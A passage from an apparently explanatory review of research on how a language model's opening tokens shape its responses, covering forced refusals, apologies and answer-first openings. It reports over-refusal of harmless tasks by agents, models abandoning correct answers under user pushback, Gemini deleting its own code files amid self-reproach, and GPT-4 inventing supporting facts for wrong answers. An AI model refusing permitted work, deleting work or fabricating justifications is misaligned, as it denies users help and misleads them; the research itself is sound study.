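| JBB-Benign (harmless) | 10.0% | 29.0% |
| OR-Bench-Hard (harmless, but looks harmful) | 11.0% | 23.7% |

Chawla and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if it contained any of 22 phrases, such as "I cannot", "sorry", "illegal" or "harmful". The forced opening contains "I cannot", so every rate in the last column would be 100% if the opening had counted. The rates must therefore describe only the text that the model added after it, which explains why the refusal rate after a forced refusal can be only 29%.

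That means the figures don't measure how often the model escapes from the forced opening. On JBB-Benign, 71% of the continuations contained none of the 22 phrases, but some of these may not have helped the user. A response could continue "it goes against my guidelines" and stop there, which would be a complete refusal with no listed phrase after the opening. Conversely, a helpful answer that warns against something illegal counts as a refusal.

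The same forced words raised the measured refusal rate by 80 percentage points on AdvBench but by only 13 on OR-Bench-Hard. Part of that gap must come from the word "because", which prompts the model to give a reason. The obvious reason for refusing a harmful request is that it is illegal or harmful, and both words are on the list. But a gap this large suggests that the request continues to affect the response after the forced refusal. If the opening had locked in everything that followed, the two kinds of request should have produced more similar results.

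In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) directly measured whether the user still gets a useful result. They trained the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B further to make two agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by issuing commands. One agent operated websites and the other wrote and ran code. They then put "I can't" at the start of the agents' responses.

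| Type of task | Measure | No forced opening | "I can't" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless web tasks | Completed | 22.4% | 10.3% |
| Harmless code-agent tasks | Completed | 84.3% | 46.8% |
| Harmful web tasks | Refused | 0% | 100% |
| Harmful code tasks | Refused | 2.6% | 11.1% |

Forcing the agents to open with "I can't" roughly halved the number of harmless tasks they completed. Hahm and colleagues attribute the drop to over-refusal, meaning the agents turned down tasks they should have done. But the figures are completion rates, so some of the lost tasks could have failed for other reasons, such as a faulty command caused by the odd opening.

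The opening "I can't" had a large effect on the code-agent tasks, raising the failure rate by 37.5 percentage points. But the agent still completed 46.8% of the tasks, so lock-in was far from complete. The agent may have recovered from the phrase more often than that figure suggests, because each task takes several steps and the phrase may have come up at every one. If there were five such steps, the agent would have had to recover about 89% of the time at each step to keep 56% of its original successes.

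The results for harmful tasks vary even more. After "I can't", the web agent refused every harmful task, while the code agent refused only 11.1% and still carried out 48.1%, down from 63.4%. Familiarity with the phrase doesn't explain the difference, because the phrase had less effect on the code tasks, where the original model had used it more. Before the extra training, 86% of the model's refusals on the code tasks began with exactly "I can't", while all its refusals on the web tasks began with "I cannot".

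The exact wording also matters. Hahm and colleagues had another model propose 100 openings and kept the one that best combined refusing harmful tasks with completing harmless ones. Openings chosen this way raised refusals of harmful tasks by an average of 68.3% for web agents and 44.6% for code agents, while performance on harmless tasks fell by only 1.8%.

These results don't show how often chance leads a model to refuse a harmless request, such as one for a packing list. The agents' extra training had made them much more likely to open with words that start a task, so they would seldom have sampled "I can't" themselves. If that opening came up in one of every 1,000 harmless code tasks, an effect of 37.5 percentage points would add about 0.4 failures per 1,000 tasks.

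An ordinary chat model may well behave differently from both of these. A base model has no training on what to do after a refusal, and Hahm and colleagues' agents had learned to get on with the task, but a chat model has typically been trained on many refusals that end after a sentence or two. It may therefore be more likely to stop after writing "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", which would leave it no chance to recover. The forced-opening rates above are probably too optimistic for such a model, but finding out by how much would require running the same test on chat models with harmless requests.

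### Why predicting a refusal is not the same as causing it

Another finding makes the first token seem much more influential. Kainan and Zychlinski (2025) showed in *Do Stop Me Now* that the model's probabilities for its first token are enough to predict, with 97% to 99.8% accuracy, what kind of response will follow. They wanted to save money by stopping predictable responses early.

Researchers built a set of about 3,000 chats in four classes. In one class, the last message was a harmful request that a model should refuse. In the others, the user said thank you, said hello or had an ordinary conversation. For every chat, they recorded the log-probabilities that a model gave to the possible first tokens of its response. To classify a new chat, they found the three chats with the most similar log-probabilities and chose the majority class.

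The method was between 99.4% and 99.7% accurate on three small models. It reached 99.8% on two reasoning models after Kainan and Zychlinski inserted an empty chain of reasoning, so that the next token would be the first of the visible answer. Accuracy was still above 97% on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose providers reveal only the 20 most probable tokens.

The experiment couldn't test whether the first token decides the response. The model computes these first-token probabilities before the decoder samples a token, so they are the same in every run of the same prompt and contain no information about which token was drawn. Suppose a harmful request gives a refusing first token 95% of the time. Over 100 runs, the classifier will predict a refusal every time, including in the five or so runs that start with something else. The causal question is whether those five end differently, which the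 classifier can't show because its prediction is the same for every run.

The probabilities do reflect the prompt, so the type of request can explain both the opening and the outcome, as with the pool of easy and hard requests.

Kainan and Zychlinski's labels strengthen this reading, because they labeled a chat as a refusal if it ended with a harmful request, without checking how the tested model responded. Their classifier therefore recognizes the type of request, and it predicts the response only to the extent that models reliably refuse such requests.

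Some apparent errors show how the prompt drives the result. Ordinary requests that landed close to the refusals were often impossible to fulfill, such as "Translate the sentence below into Japanese" with no sentence below. The model has to explain what is missing, which can begin much like a refusal. In another test, the researchers asked for a Black Forest cake recipe, once normally and once with an instruction that the assistant could not provide it. The instruction moved the first-token probabilities toward those for harmful requests. The researchers did change a cause in this test, but it was the instruction, not the first token.

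The classifier's near-perfect accuracy supports the view that, for clear-cut requests, the type of response is mostly settled before the first token is sampled. But it adds nothing to what the forced-opening experiments found about the effect of the token itself.

### After the refusal

A refusal can also affect the rest of a conversation. If the model refuses to write the packing list and the user regenerates the response, the refusal is removed from the context and the model samples again from the original request. If the chance of a refusal was 9%, the second attempt has a 91% chance of avoiding one. If the prompt causes a refusal in 95% of runs, regenerating will seldom help.

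If the user writes a new message instead, the refusal stays in the text that the model reads, so its bad opening could also affect the next response.

Kainan and Zychlinski built chats that offer some indirect evidence. They started several hundred with a harmful request and had a model respond. A language model then wrote the user's next message, turning to a legitimate question if the response was a refusal. They labeled these chats as ordinary conversation. They also built chats in which a harmless exchange came before a harmful request, and labeled those as refusals.

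The latest message seems to have mattered much more than what the assistant had said before it. If one refusal usually led to another, the first-token probabilities after the legitimate question would often have resembled those for a refusal, and the classifier would have confused the two. But with 99.4% accuracy on about 3,000 chats, it made only about 18 errors of any kind, far fewer than the several hundred chats that began with a harmful request.

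This is still weak evidence about persistence. The classifier had examples of these mixed chats to compare with, so it could have learned to recognize them as a separate group even if the earlier refusal had made the model somewhat more hesitant. A user who moves on to a new question also makes it easy for the model to stop refusing. Someone who has just had a harmless request refused is more likely to repeat it or explain why it is harmless, and the model might then refuse again. Measuring this would require applying the forced-opening experiment to the previous turn, with the same follow-up message placed after a refusal in half of the conversations and after a neutral reply in the other half.

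## Apologetic openings

A model can also open with "I'm sorry" when it isn't refusing anything. Chatbots commonly use the phrase to decline a request ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that"), admit an error ("I'm sorry, the total should be 12") or express sympathy ("I'm sorry to hear that your trip was canceled").

Counting the word "sorry" reveals little about how a response will continue, because the word can express either apology or sympathy. *SaFeRDialogues* (2021) describes chatbots trained to respond well when someone objected to an offensive remark. They apologized in about 90% of their responses to such objections. In ordinary conversations, spot checks found that most uses of "sorry" were sympathetic.

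A "sorry" that begins a refusal works like other refusing openings, and one that expresses sympathy isn't a comment on the quality of the answer. A "sorry" that admits an error is different because it adds to the context a statement that something has gone wrong. If the model continues consistently with that statement, it could make more errors.

The first few words of an apology don't always show whether the response will correct an error or explain a limitation. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) quotes two responses that both begin "I apologize for the". One corrects an average from 11 to about 12.167, and the other explains that the model can't provide citations.

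At the start of a conversation, a model has not yet made an error to apologize for, so one asked for a packing list would have no reason to open with "I apologize for my mistake". It could still do so by chance, especially if it has a strong habit of apologizing. When the bots in *SaFeRDialogues* had to keep up a persona in ordinary conversation, 25% of their responses contained "sorry", and only 40% of those suited the context. About 15% of all responses therefore contained a misplaced "sorry", although these were 2021 models trained specifically in how to apologize.

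### Cause, symptom or politeness

If responses that admit an error turn out worse than others, the apology could be the cause. In the texts models learn from, people who apologize for a mistake have usually made one, and some go on to make more. A model that has learned this pattern might write worse answers after an apology.

The apology could also be a symptom. A model often apologizes because it has already given a wrong answer and the user has complained. Both the answer and the complaint stay in the context, and they could make the next answer worse with or without an apology. (Earlier errors can raise the rate of later ones, an effect called self-conditioning.)

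Or the apology could be mere politeness, a habit from training that has no connection with the content of the answer. The three explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Are apologetic responses worse in ordinary use? | Would removing only the apology help? |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Yes | Yes |
| Symptom | Yes | No |
| Politeness | No | No |

Ordinary conversations can count against politeness, but telling a cause from a symptom again takes a forced opening.

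### Apologizing without changing the answer

In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) measured how often an apology goes with a change of answer. They asked 14 models 210 questions that called for a fact, an explanation or advice. They then challenged each answer, whether or not it was right, with messages ranging from mild doubt to "That's completely false." They kept each model's first answer to a question the same across challenges, so differences between its replies couldn't come from differences in that answer.

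This produced 32,340 replies. Another model labeled whether each reply kept, softened, dropped or replaced the original claim, and separately whether the reply explicitly apologized. Its labels matched a human's 97.2% of the time for apologies but only 70.9% of the time for claims, mostly because kept and softened claims are hard to tell apart.

Overall, 32.7% of the replies contained an apology. Of these, 58.7% kept the original claim, compared with 68.1% of the replies without an apology. The gap is 9.4 percentage points. The earlier variance calculation gives the share that the apology explains:

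0.327 × 0.673 × 0.094² / (0.65 × 0.35) = 0.009

Knowing whether a reply apologized therefore explains less than 1% of the variance in whether it kept its claim.

Most apologetic replies kept the original claim, which would be unlikely if an apology strongly locked the model into a retraction. The user had just said the answer was wrong and the model had apologized, so everything in the recent text pointed toward a retraction. Keeping the claim was usually right, at least for the factual questions, where two judge models rated about 96% of the first answers correct.

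Even the 9.4 points may overstate the effect of an apology, because the figure pools models that behave very differently. Grok 4.1 and Qwen 2.5 72B kept their claims in at least 90% of all replies and more than 85% of apologetic ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B kept theirs in 34% to 41% of all replies and fewer than half of apologetic ones. These differences between models are much larger than the gap between replies with and without an apology. If the models that drop their claims more often also apologize more, that alone could produce the whole gap, as the hard requests did in the earlier pool. Pooling could also hide an effect in some models.

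The share of replies with an apology also rose with pressure from the user, from 22.5% after mild challenges to 42.4% after strong ones. Alnasser and colleagues found no corresponding rise in changed claims, and they conclude that apologies mainly serve to repair the relationship with the user.

The study's labels cover an apology anywhere in the reply, which limits what they can show about openings. One model, challenged on the date of the Berlin Wall's fall, agreed with the user, repeated 1989 and only then apologized for the error. An apology that follows the claim can't have affected it. But if only half of the apologies came before the claim, and the rest made no difference, the gap for the early apologies would be about 19 points, and 49% of those replies would still have kept the claim.

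### Apologies under repeated rejection

Alnasser and colleagues challenged each answer only once. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) studied what happens when the user keeps rejecting the model's answers. They describe the model's responses as showing emotional distress, meaning language that expresses frustration, despair or self-criticism, and leave open whether any inner state lies behind it.

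A typical conversation began with an unsolvable puzzle, such as reaching 156 from the numbers 4, 6, 25 and 100 without producing 150 along the way. After each attempt the user wrote something like "No, that's not right. Try again." Conversations had either three or eight turns. Soligo and colleagues also used simple questions, such as the capital of France, and real requests from users of other chatbots. In some puzzle conversations they made the rejections angry, disappointed or sarcastic. They sampled 4,000 responses at temperature 1 from each of nine models, including Google's commercial Gemini and open Gemma models.

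Claude Sonnet 4 then found the most negative phrase in each response and rated it from 0 to 10. A plain apology for failing to find the solution scores 1 or 2, giving up in frustration scores 3 or 4, and text that breaks down into capital letters and rows of sad faces scores 9 or 10. Soligo and colleagues count scores of 5 or more as high frustration. A second judge model rescored 260 responses, and 78% of its scores were within one point of the first model's.

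In the eight-turn conversations, which involved repeated rejection, Gemma 27B's average frustration score rose from 1.5 at the first turn to 5.5 at the eighth. More than 70% of its conversations reached high frustration. Most of the models were from outside the Gemma and Gemini families, and fewer than 1% of their conversations reached that level.

Soligo and colleagues ran two variations that help to show whether Gemma's own apologetic text drives the rise. In one, the user replied "Okay" or "Continue" instead of rejecting the answer. In the other, the user still rejected the answers, but the researchers replaced each of the model's earlier responses with a note saying that the response had been omitted.

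| What Gemma read in the puzzle conversations | Average score | Responses with high frustration |
|---|---|---|
| Its earlier responses and neutral replies | Flat at about 1.7 | Almost none |
| Rejections, with its earlier responses hidden | Rose from 1.7 to 3.4 | About 14% by turn 5 |
| Its earlier responses and rejections | Rose from 1.5 to 5.5 | About 80% by turn 5 |

With neutral replies, Gemma's responses stayed about as negative as a plain apology throughout the conversation. Mildly negative text in the context did not escalate by itself, even though the model was still failing at the puzzle. Rejection caused some escalation alone and far more when combined with the model's own earlier text.

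Hiding the earlier responses removes both their wording and the failed attempts they contain. In a follow-up, *Gemma gets help mitigating frustration and self deletion*, Neil Shah changed only the wording. He took conversations in which Gemma 3 27B had reached a score of 6 or more by turn 5 or turn 10, and rewrote all its earlier responses in a calm tone while keeping their factual content. When the rejections resumed, the score climbed back to 5 or more within five to seven turns. Shah concludes that the situation regenerates the frustration, which isn't stored in the conversation history. This may be slightly too strong, because the calmer wording did keep the score down for several turns. But if the earlier apologies had been the main cause, removing them should have kept it down for longer.

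In *Failing to ragebait the new Gemma*, Dhoot and Shah edited Gemma 4's first six responses to sound frustrated and let the conversation continue. Its frustration scores fell sharply as soon as it wrote its own responses again, although on math puzzles they stayed somewhat above normal. Gemma 3, by contrast, continued at the same level of frustration. Dhoot and Shah don't know what changed between the two models.

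### Forcing an emotional opening

Soligo and colleagues also ran a forced-opening experiment. They took 20 of Gemma's high-frustration responses, ten to puzzles and ten to text questions, and kept only the opening of each. They cut the puzzle responses either 20 tokens in, while the text was still neutral, or at the first emotional words. They cut the responses to text questions only at the first emotional words. Claude Sonnet paraphrased the openings so that other models wouldn't have to continue in Gemma's style.

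Six models then wrote 50 continuations from each cut. These were the base and chat versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The earlier conversation stayed in the context, but the user sent no further messages. The judge scored only the new text, so the forced words couldn't raise the score.

| Where the forced text ended | Questions | Model | Continuations with high frustration |
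|---|---|---|---|
| After 20 tokens | Puzzles | Gemma chat | 6% |
| After 20 tokens | Puzzles | Gemma base | 2% |
| After 20 tokens | Puzzles | Qwen chat, OLMo chat | 0% |
| At the first emotional words | Text questions | OLMo base | 14% |
| At the first emotional words | Text questions | Gemma base | 8% |
| At the first emotional words | Text questions | Qwen base | 5% |

The later cut more closely matches an apologetic opening. One of the forced texts contained agreement with the user, annoyance at making the same mistakes again and an apology. Although the base models had no chat training that might have made their text calmer, between 86% and 95% of their continuations scored below 5, with averages from 1.5 for Qwen to 2.3 for OLMo. On the puzzles, no base model averaged more than 1.5 from either cut. The text that followed an emotional start was therefore usually no more emotional than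 a plain apology.

Across the conditions, chat training raised the frustration in Gemma's continuations and lowered it in Qwen's and OLMo's. Gemma's chat version also reached high frustration in 6% of continuations from a neutral start, so emotional language could appear without an emotional opening.

As with other forced openings, the paraphrased text may have had less effect than words the model would have sampled itself. The scores measure tone rather than correctness, so a calm continuation could still give the wrong answer.

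Another experiment suggests that the first emotional word is partly a symptom of a change already under way in the model. Soligo and colleagues converted the activations in Gemma's middle layers into scores for about 1,200 emotion words. In 12 high-frustration conversations, the scores for every basic emotion except joy were already raised before the first emotional word appeared. The method measures how strongly the activations point toward certain words, so it may partly pick up upcoming wording, but that would still mean the model was moving toward emotional language before it wrote any.

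### Training the escalation away

To reduce the frustration, Soligo and colleagues used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make one of each pair more probable relative to the other. To get calm responses to unsolvable puzzles, they added reassuring messages to the prompts, such as a statement that the model was naturally calm. In three-turn conversations, this lowered the average frustration score from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5% of responses still reached high frustration. They kept the responses that scored 0 or 1, removed the reassurance from the prompts, and paired each response with a higher-scoring one (3 or more) to the same puzzle.

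One round of training on 280 such pairs reduced the share of high-frustration responses from 35% to 0.3%, averaged over all the tests. It also worked on text questions, although the training pairs contained only puzzles. It didn't lower the model's scores on tests of math, science and reasoning. Training Gemma to imitate 650 calm responses had no such benefit. One version of that approach slightly increased frustration, perhaps because it made responses longer, which left more room for emotional language.

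Many of the calm responses in the training pairs still apologize. In one pair, both responses begin "You are absolutely right to", but the calm one then examines whether the puzzle might be impossible, while the other expresses deep frustration with its repeated failures. Another calm response apologizes twice and says that it feels terrible about misleading the user. The judge still gave it a score of 0, which shows how lenient the judge could be at the low end of the scale. The training could therefore stop the escalation without teaching the model to avoid apologetic openings.

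The training was much less effective once the text had become strongly negative. In a further test, Soligo and colleagues took responses that scored 7 or more, cut them 200 tokens before the end, paraphrased them and had the models continue. The trained model's continuations still showed high frustration 38% of the time, less often than the original chat version's and about as often as the base version's. No model recovered consistently.

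When the base version of Gemma continued responses to text questions from their first emotional words, only 8% of its continuations reached high frustration. The two tests used different texts, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that a long stretch of extreme language has far more influence than an emotional opening. The trained model would also rarely produce such a stretch by itself.

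### Gemini's self-reproach loops

The best-known real case of such language involved Gemini in 2025. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1173* dates the reports from June to early August. According to Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug* (2025), a June screenshot showed Gemini calling itself a fool that no one could trust any longer, and it then deleted the code files it had created. Ars Technica's *Google Gemini struggles to write code* reported another case, in which Gemini wrote "I am a disgrace" more than 80 times in a row.

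On August 7, Logan Kilpatrick, a product lead at Google, called the problem an "annoying infinite looping bug" and said the company was working on a fix. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Ars Technica that the bug affected less than 1% of Gemini traffic and that updates had already partly addressed it.

The loops show how persistent self-critical text can become. After a model has repeated a sentence dozens of times, nearly everything in the recent context predicts another repetition. But the loops are poor evidence that an unlucky apology starts the process. The response with the 80 repetitions came from a coding session that had begun well, as PC Gamer's headline, *Google's Gemini AI tells a Redditor it's cautiously optimistic*, indicates. The self-reproach came after repeated failures to fix a bug.

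Google's explanation, "looping", describes the repetition but not what started it. The screenshots are also a selected sample, since few people post a conversation in which Gemini apologized once and then fixed the code. In controlled tests, Soligo and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro often produced harsh self-criticism, but neither became incoherent as Gemma did.

### The experiment nobody seems to have run

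No published experiment appears to have changed only an apologetic first token and then scored the quality of the answer. Much of the research on apologies by AI systems examines how they affect people. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), for instance, compared users' preferences among rote, empathic and explanatory apologies. *AI Apology* (2024), a review of the field, found too little evidence to say what difference an explicit "sorry" makes within an apology.

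Research on how models respond to pushback comes closer. *Are You Sure?* (2023) recorded both apologies and changed answers, but it counted a conversation as apologetic if any of the model's messages contained a word such as "sorry". Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, ran about 760,000 replays on eleven models. They compared each replay, which contained a question, a fixed answer and a line of pushback, with an identical one without the pushback. They varied the wording of the pushback, the text of the fixed answer and the format of the reply, but not whether the reply began with an apology. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) varied how much the model could write before it had to answer, and found that this affects whether pushback leads it to correct itself or to give in.

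*From Apology to Action* (2026) did plant apologies in the context. It placed AI agents in a game and, in one condition, told them whether they and their opponent had apologized in the previous round. It then measured whether the agents apologized again, not whether they answered correctly.

The missing test would be fairly simple. An experimenter could take questions with known answers and force the reply to open with "I apologize" in half of the runs and with a neutral phrase in the other half. The neutral phrase would have to be chosen carefully, because one like "Let me check" might prompt the model to check its work. The experimenter would also have to measure how often the model opens with the apology without being forced to.

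The test should cover three situations: a new question, a correct answer that the user disputes, and a wrong answer that the user disputes. An apology might help in the third. Suppose it made a model 9 percentage points more likely to change a disputed answer, whether or not the answer was right. If 960 of 1,000 disputed answers were correct, the apology would cause the model to abandon about 86 correct answers and reconsider about 4 wrong ones. If only 500 were correct, it would cause the model to abandon 45 correct answers and reconsider 45 wrong ones. The same opening could therefore do much more harm in a model that is usually right than in one that is often wrong, and averaging over both kinds of disputed answer could hide the effect.

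## Openings that state an answer

The first token of a response can also be the answer. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether 9,791 is a prime number, and the response opens with "No". The correct answer is yes, but the model then has to write its explanation after that "No". To check by hand that 9,791 is prime, a person would divide it by each of the 25 primes below its square root and find that none goes in evenly.

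A model that answers in its first token cannot make such a check before answering. It computes the scores for each token in one forward pass, which runs the text once through a fixed number of layers. Each layer can use the results of the layer before it, so the number of layers limits how many steps can build on one another, however hard the question is. Writing out the working gets around this limit because each intermediate result becomes input for the next pass.

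*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) cites a proof about this limit by Merrill and Sabharwal. The proof implies that a single pass can't determine in general whether a network contains a route from one point to another, unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false. It concerns problems that can grow without limit, so it doesn't show that a network of 14 cities is too large for a particular model. But it gives a reason to expect errors when a model answers before working through the problem.

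### Hallucination snowballing

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Zhang and colleagues suspected that a wrong first answer leads models to invent support for it, and they wrote 500 yes-or-no questions of each of three kinds to find out:

- Is this number prime? All the numbers were primes between 1,000 and 20,000, so the answer was always yes.
- Was there ever a US senator who represented a given state and attended a given college? The answer was always no.
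- Given a list of 12 one-way flights among 14 cities, is there a route from one city to another? The answer was always no.

Zhang and colleagues put these questions to ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and GPT-4 under greedy decoding. ChatGPT's first token was "Yes" or "No" 98.4% of the time, and GPT-4's was 95.7% of the time. Whenever a model answered wrongly, it went on to justify the answer. They then asked the same model about the false claim in its justification in a new session.

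For one question, GPT-4 was given a list of flights and asked for a route from city F to city I. The flights formed two separate networks of seven cities, with F in one and I in the other. GPT-4 opened with "Yes" and gave the route F, H, K, G, B, I. Four of these five flights were on the list, but the flight from K to G, which would have connected the two networks, was not. In a new session with the same list, GPT-4 answered that there was no direct flight from K to G.

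GPT-4 also wrongly said that 9,791 was not prime. It gave the factors 13 and 751, whose product is 9,763, and then in separate sessions it said that 9,791 was not divisible by either.

| Questions | ChatGPT: wrong answers | ChatGPT: false claims rejected separately | GPT-4: wrong answers | GPT-4: false claims rejected separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 82.0% | 96.6% | 88.4% | 94.3% |
| Primes | 67.8% | 36.9% | 74.8% | 92.5% |
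| Senators | 30.6% | 68.6% | 87.0% | 74.3% |
| Average | 60.1% | 67.4% | 83.4% | 87.0% |

Zhang and colleagues call this hallucination snowballing: an early error leads to further errors that the model would not otherwise make. GPT-4 occasionally went back and corrected itself. (*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, from 2025, likewise found that models can retract their own wrong answers but seldom do.)

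The results for primes are weaker evidence than they look. Because every number was prime, the correct answer to "Is it divisible by 13?" was always no. A model that said "No" to every question about numbers would get all the original questions wrong and then reject all its own false claims, without doing any division. The flight questions don't have this problem, because the errors began with "Yes" and the model had to say "No" to reject the invented flight.

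Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the questions, which led the models to write their working before answering. ChatGPT's average error rate fell from 60.1% to 9.4% and GPT-4's from 83.4% to 3.9%. This fits the idea that answering too early caused the errors, but the change also gave the models more computation, and the experiment can't separate these two explanations. Forcing the opposite first token would have tested its effect most directly, but they didn't do this.

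Sampling luck explains very little of these errors. Under greedy decoding, the wrong answers were the models' preferred ones. When Zhang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.9 instead, GPT-4's average error rate barely moved, from 83.4% to 81.7%. Suppose that its preferred answer had the same probability q on every question. The error rate under sampling would then be

0.834 × q + 0.166 × (1 − q) = 0.817

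which gives a q of about 97%. Someone who regenerated a wrong response would nearly always have got the same wrong opening again.

### Later tests of answering first

*HALoGEN* (2025), a large hallucination benchmark, reuses the senator and flight questions, but nobody seems to have published a direct rerun of the experiment on current reasoning models. Since these models write out their reasoning before the visible answer, they should avoid most of these errors for the same reason that models prompted with "Let's think step by step" did.

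A tentative answer inside the hidden reasoning could still have a similar effect. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes a case in which gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, guessed that a researcher had received an honor "maybe in 2005" and then made up details to support the guess. *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that later steps in faulty reasoning tend to draw on earlier hallucinated steps, which makes the errors hard to correct.

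But reasoning models don't seem to settle on an answer at the start. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) cut the reasoning of three models at nine points and sampled 16 continuations from each point. Commitment to the final solution built up over much of the reasoning and jumped by 11 to 44 percentage points around the first solution step the model tried.

Models can still answer first when they don't reason beforehand. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, with thinking off, whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. With a ten-line prompt that told it to work through the situation and the goal first, the model was right in all 100 runs of a follow-up check. Jo then added the same instruction to a commercial interview-coaching product's prompt, which was more than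 60 lines long and also told the model to "lead with specifics". With that prompt, the model was right in 0 of 20 runs with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

Jo blames the answer-first order, but the longer prompt also limited the length of the answer and had the model play a job candidate, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the order. In one response from a separate trial, the model opened with "Short answer: Walk", then noted that the car had to be at the wash and ended by advising the user to drive. Jo treats this as a premature commitment, but the model also recovered from it, whereas GPT-4 in 2023 would typically have defended walking.

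*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) compares the two orders using survey questions about affordable housing. Each of three models gave a choice alone, a choice followed by an explanation, and an explanation followed by a choice. Gemma gave the same answer as it did without an explanation 98.6% of the time when the choice came first, but only 64.7% of the time when the explanation came first. Agreement fell from 96.4% to 79.4% for Qwen and from 79.4% to 70.3% for Phi. The drops show that the order changes the answer, but not which order is better, because these questions have no correct answer.

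There is evidence from diffusion language models that settling on an answer early can reduce accuracy. These models can fill in text out of order, so they may fix the answer before finishing the reasoning that precedes it in the text. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) found that delaying the answer in three such models improved accuracy more than a matching delay to part of the reasoning. The test's template itself made the models settle on answers earlier, so the benefit may be smaller in ordinary use.

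### Branching at the first token

If a model's most probable first token leads it to answer too soon, a less probable one might lead to a better response. Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, tested this on Google's PaLM-2 and two small open models. For each question, they started a separate response with each of the ten most probable first tokens and continued it greedily.

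When asked whether the actor Nicolas Cage was born in an even or odd year, PaLM-2 Large normally answered odd. When Wang and Zhou forced it to start with the fourth most probable first token, it answered "1964, an even year." The model could produce the right birth year, but its usual opening led it to answer without stating the year.

Branching produces ten responses, and most of them may be wrong. In a problem about the price of 16 glasses, the greedy response was $60 and several alternatives agreed. The tenth token led to a worked solution and the correct price, $64. A majority vote would therefore have failed, so Wang and Zhou chose the response with the most confident answer. They measured confidence as

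Δ = average over the answer's tokens of (p₁ − p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two leading candidates at each position. In the Cage example, Δ was 0.117 for the greedy answer and 0.949 for the one that began with 1964.

| Model | Task | Greedy | Majority of ten samples | Branching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM-2 Large | School math (GSM8K) | 34.8% | 40.6% | 63.2% |
| Mistral-7B | School math (GSM8K) | 9.9% | 12.9% | 25.1% |

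On the birth-year questions, branching raised PaLM-2 Large's accuracy from 57% to 95%. Ordinary sampling helped much less, because nearly all the samples began with a direct answer. As with GPT-4's wrong answers, the model would have avoided the bad opening only by chance.

These were mostly base models. The version of Mistral-7B trained to follow instructions improved only from 31.2% to 38.2% on the same math problems, probably because its training had already made worked solutions more likely. A follow-up, *GCoT-Decoding* (2026), found that the most probable first tokens often lead to clusters of very similar wrong solutions. It therefore includes less probable first tokens and branches again where the model's confidence first dips.

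Wang and Zhou also tried branching later in the response. This seldom led to the right answer on a math problem once the response had started with the wrong number, but it still could on the birth-year questions.

### Supplying the correct first token

For questions that need recall more than reasoning, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, compare a model's failure to recall a fact with a person's failure to find a familiar word until someone supplies its first sound. They force the model to begin with the first token of the correct answer, then let it complete the answer greedily, a method called first-token cueing. They tested 16 chat models with between 270 million and 72 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions. Their main results exclude one-token answers, because the cue would be the whole answer.

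Without the cue, Llama-3.1 8B got 4,628 of 12,253 questions wrong. The cue corrected 46.3% of these errors and made 5.5% of the correct answers wrong, raising accuracy from 62% to 76%. Across the 16 models, it corrected between 21.6% and 48.6% of errors.

Other forced openings didn't have this effect. The table gives Llama-3.1 8B's accuracy on TriviaQA trivia questions, including those with one-token answers. The last two rows cover only questions where the model had a likely alternative to the correct first token.

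| Forced opening | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| A random token | 77.2% | 53.1% |
| "Given the question, my answer is:" | 77.2% | 78.0% |
| The most probable token other than the correct one | 66.3% | 51.7% |
| The correct first token | 66.3% | 86.1% |

The generic prefix didn't help because it adds no information about the answer. The model still has to choose the answer's first token after the colon. For recall, then, the important token is the first one of the answer, wherever it comes in the response.

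The 51.7% accuracy after a supposedly wrong first token overstates how often models recover from a wrong start. Of these responses, 38.5% exactly matched an accepted answer, which would be impossible if the first token were truly wrong. The forced token must have begun another accepted form of the answer or been something the scoring ignores, such as "the". Only about a fifth of the remaining responses were correct.

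### Ignorance or bad luck

The first token may be wrong because the model hasn't learned the answer. In that case, sampling a different token would at best have produced a correct guess.

The snowballing experiment only partly answers this objection. GPT-4 could recognize that there was no flight from K to G, so an inability to read the list doesn't explain why it made one up. But checking one flight is much easier than searching for a route, and a model can recognize a false claim without being able to find the right answer. GPT-4 got 95.8% of the flight questions right when it wrote its working first, which is better evidence that it could find the answer.

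The correct first token is also a hint, so cueing is open to a different version of the objection. Someone who is told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" might guess Paris without knowing the answer. Sok and colleagues therefore paired questions with the same type of answer, such as two whose answers are cities, and gave the model the start of either the correct answer or the other question's answer. They matched the two starts so that the model assigned them about equal probability, and used only questions where the correct start was not among the model's top candidates.

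Llama-3.1 8B followed both kinds of start, changing its original answer on 74% of questions after a correct start and on 78% after an incorrect one. An incorrect start almost never led to a correct answer. This is close to full lock-in, but the instructions asked for only the answer, which left little room for a correction.

The model was, however, more confident in its continuation of the correct start than of the incorrect one on 67% of questions. For the other three models tested this way, the figure was between 60% and 65%. If the cue were only a hint, these figures should have been about 50%. The models therefore seem to have had some knowledge of answers they failed to produce, but the difference is modest, and some of the corrected errors were probably good guesses.

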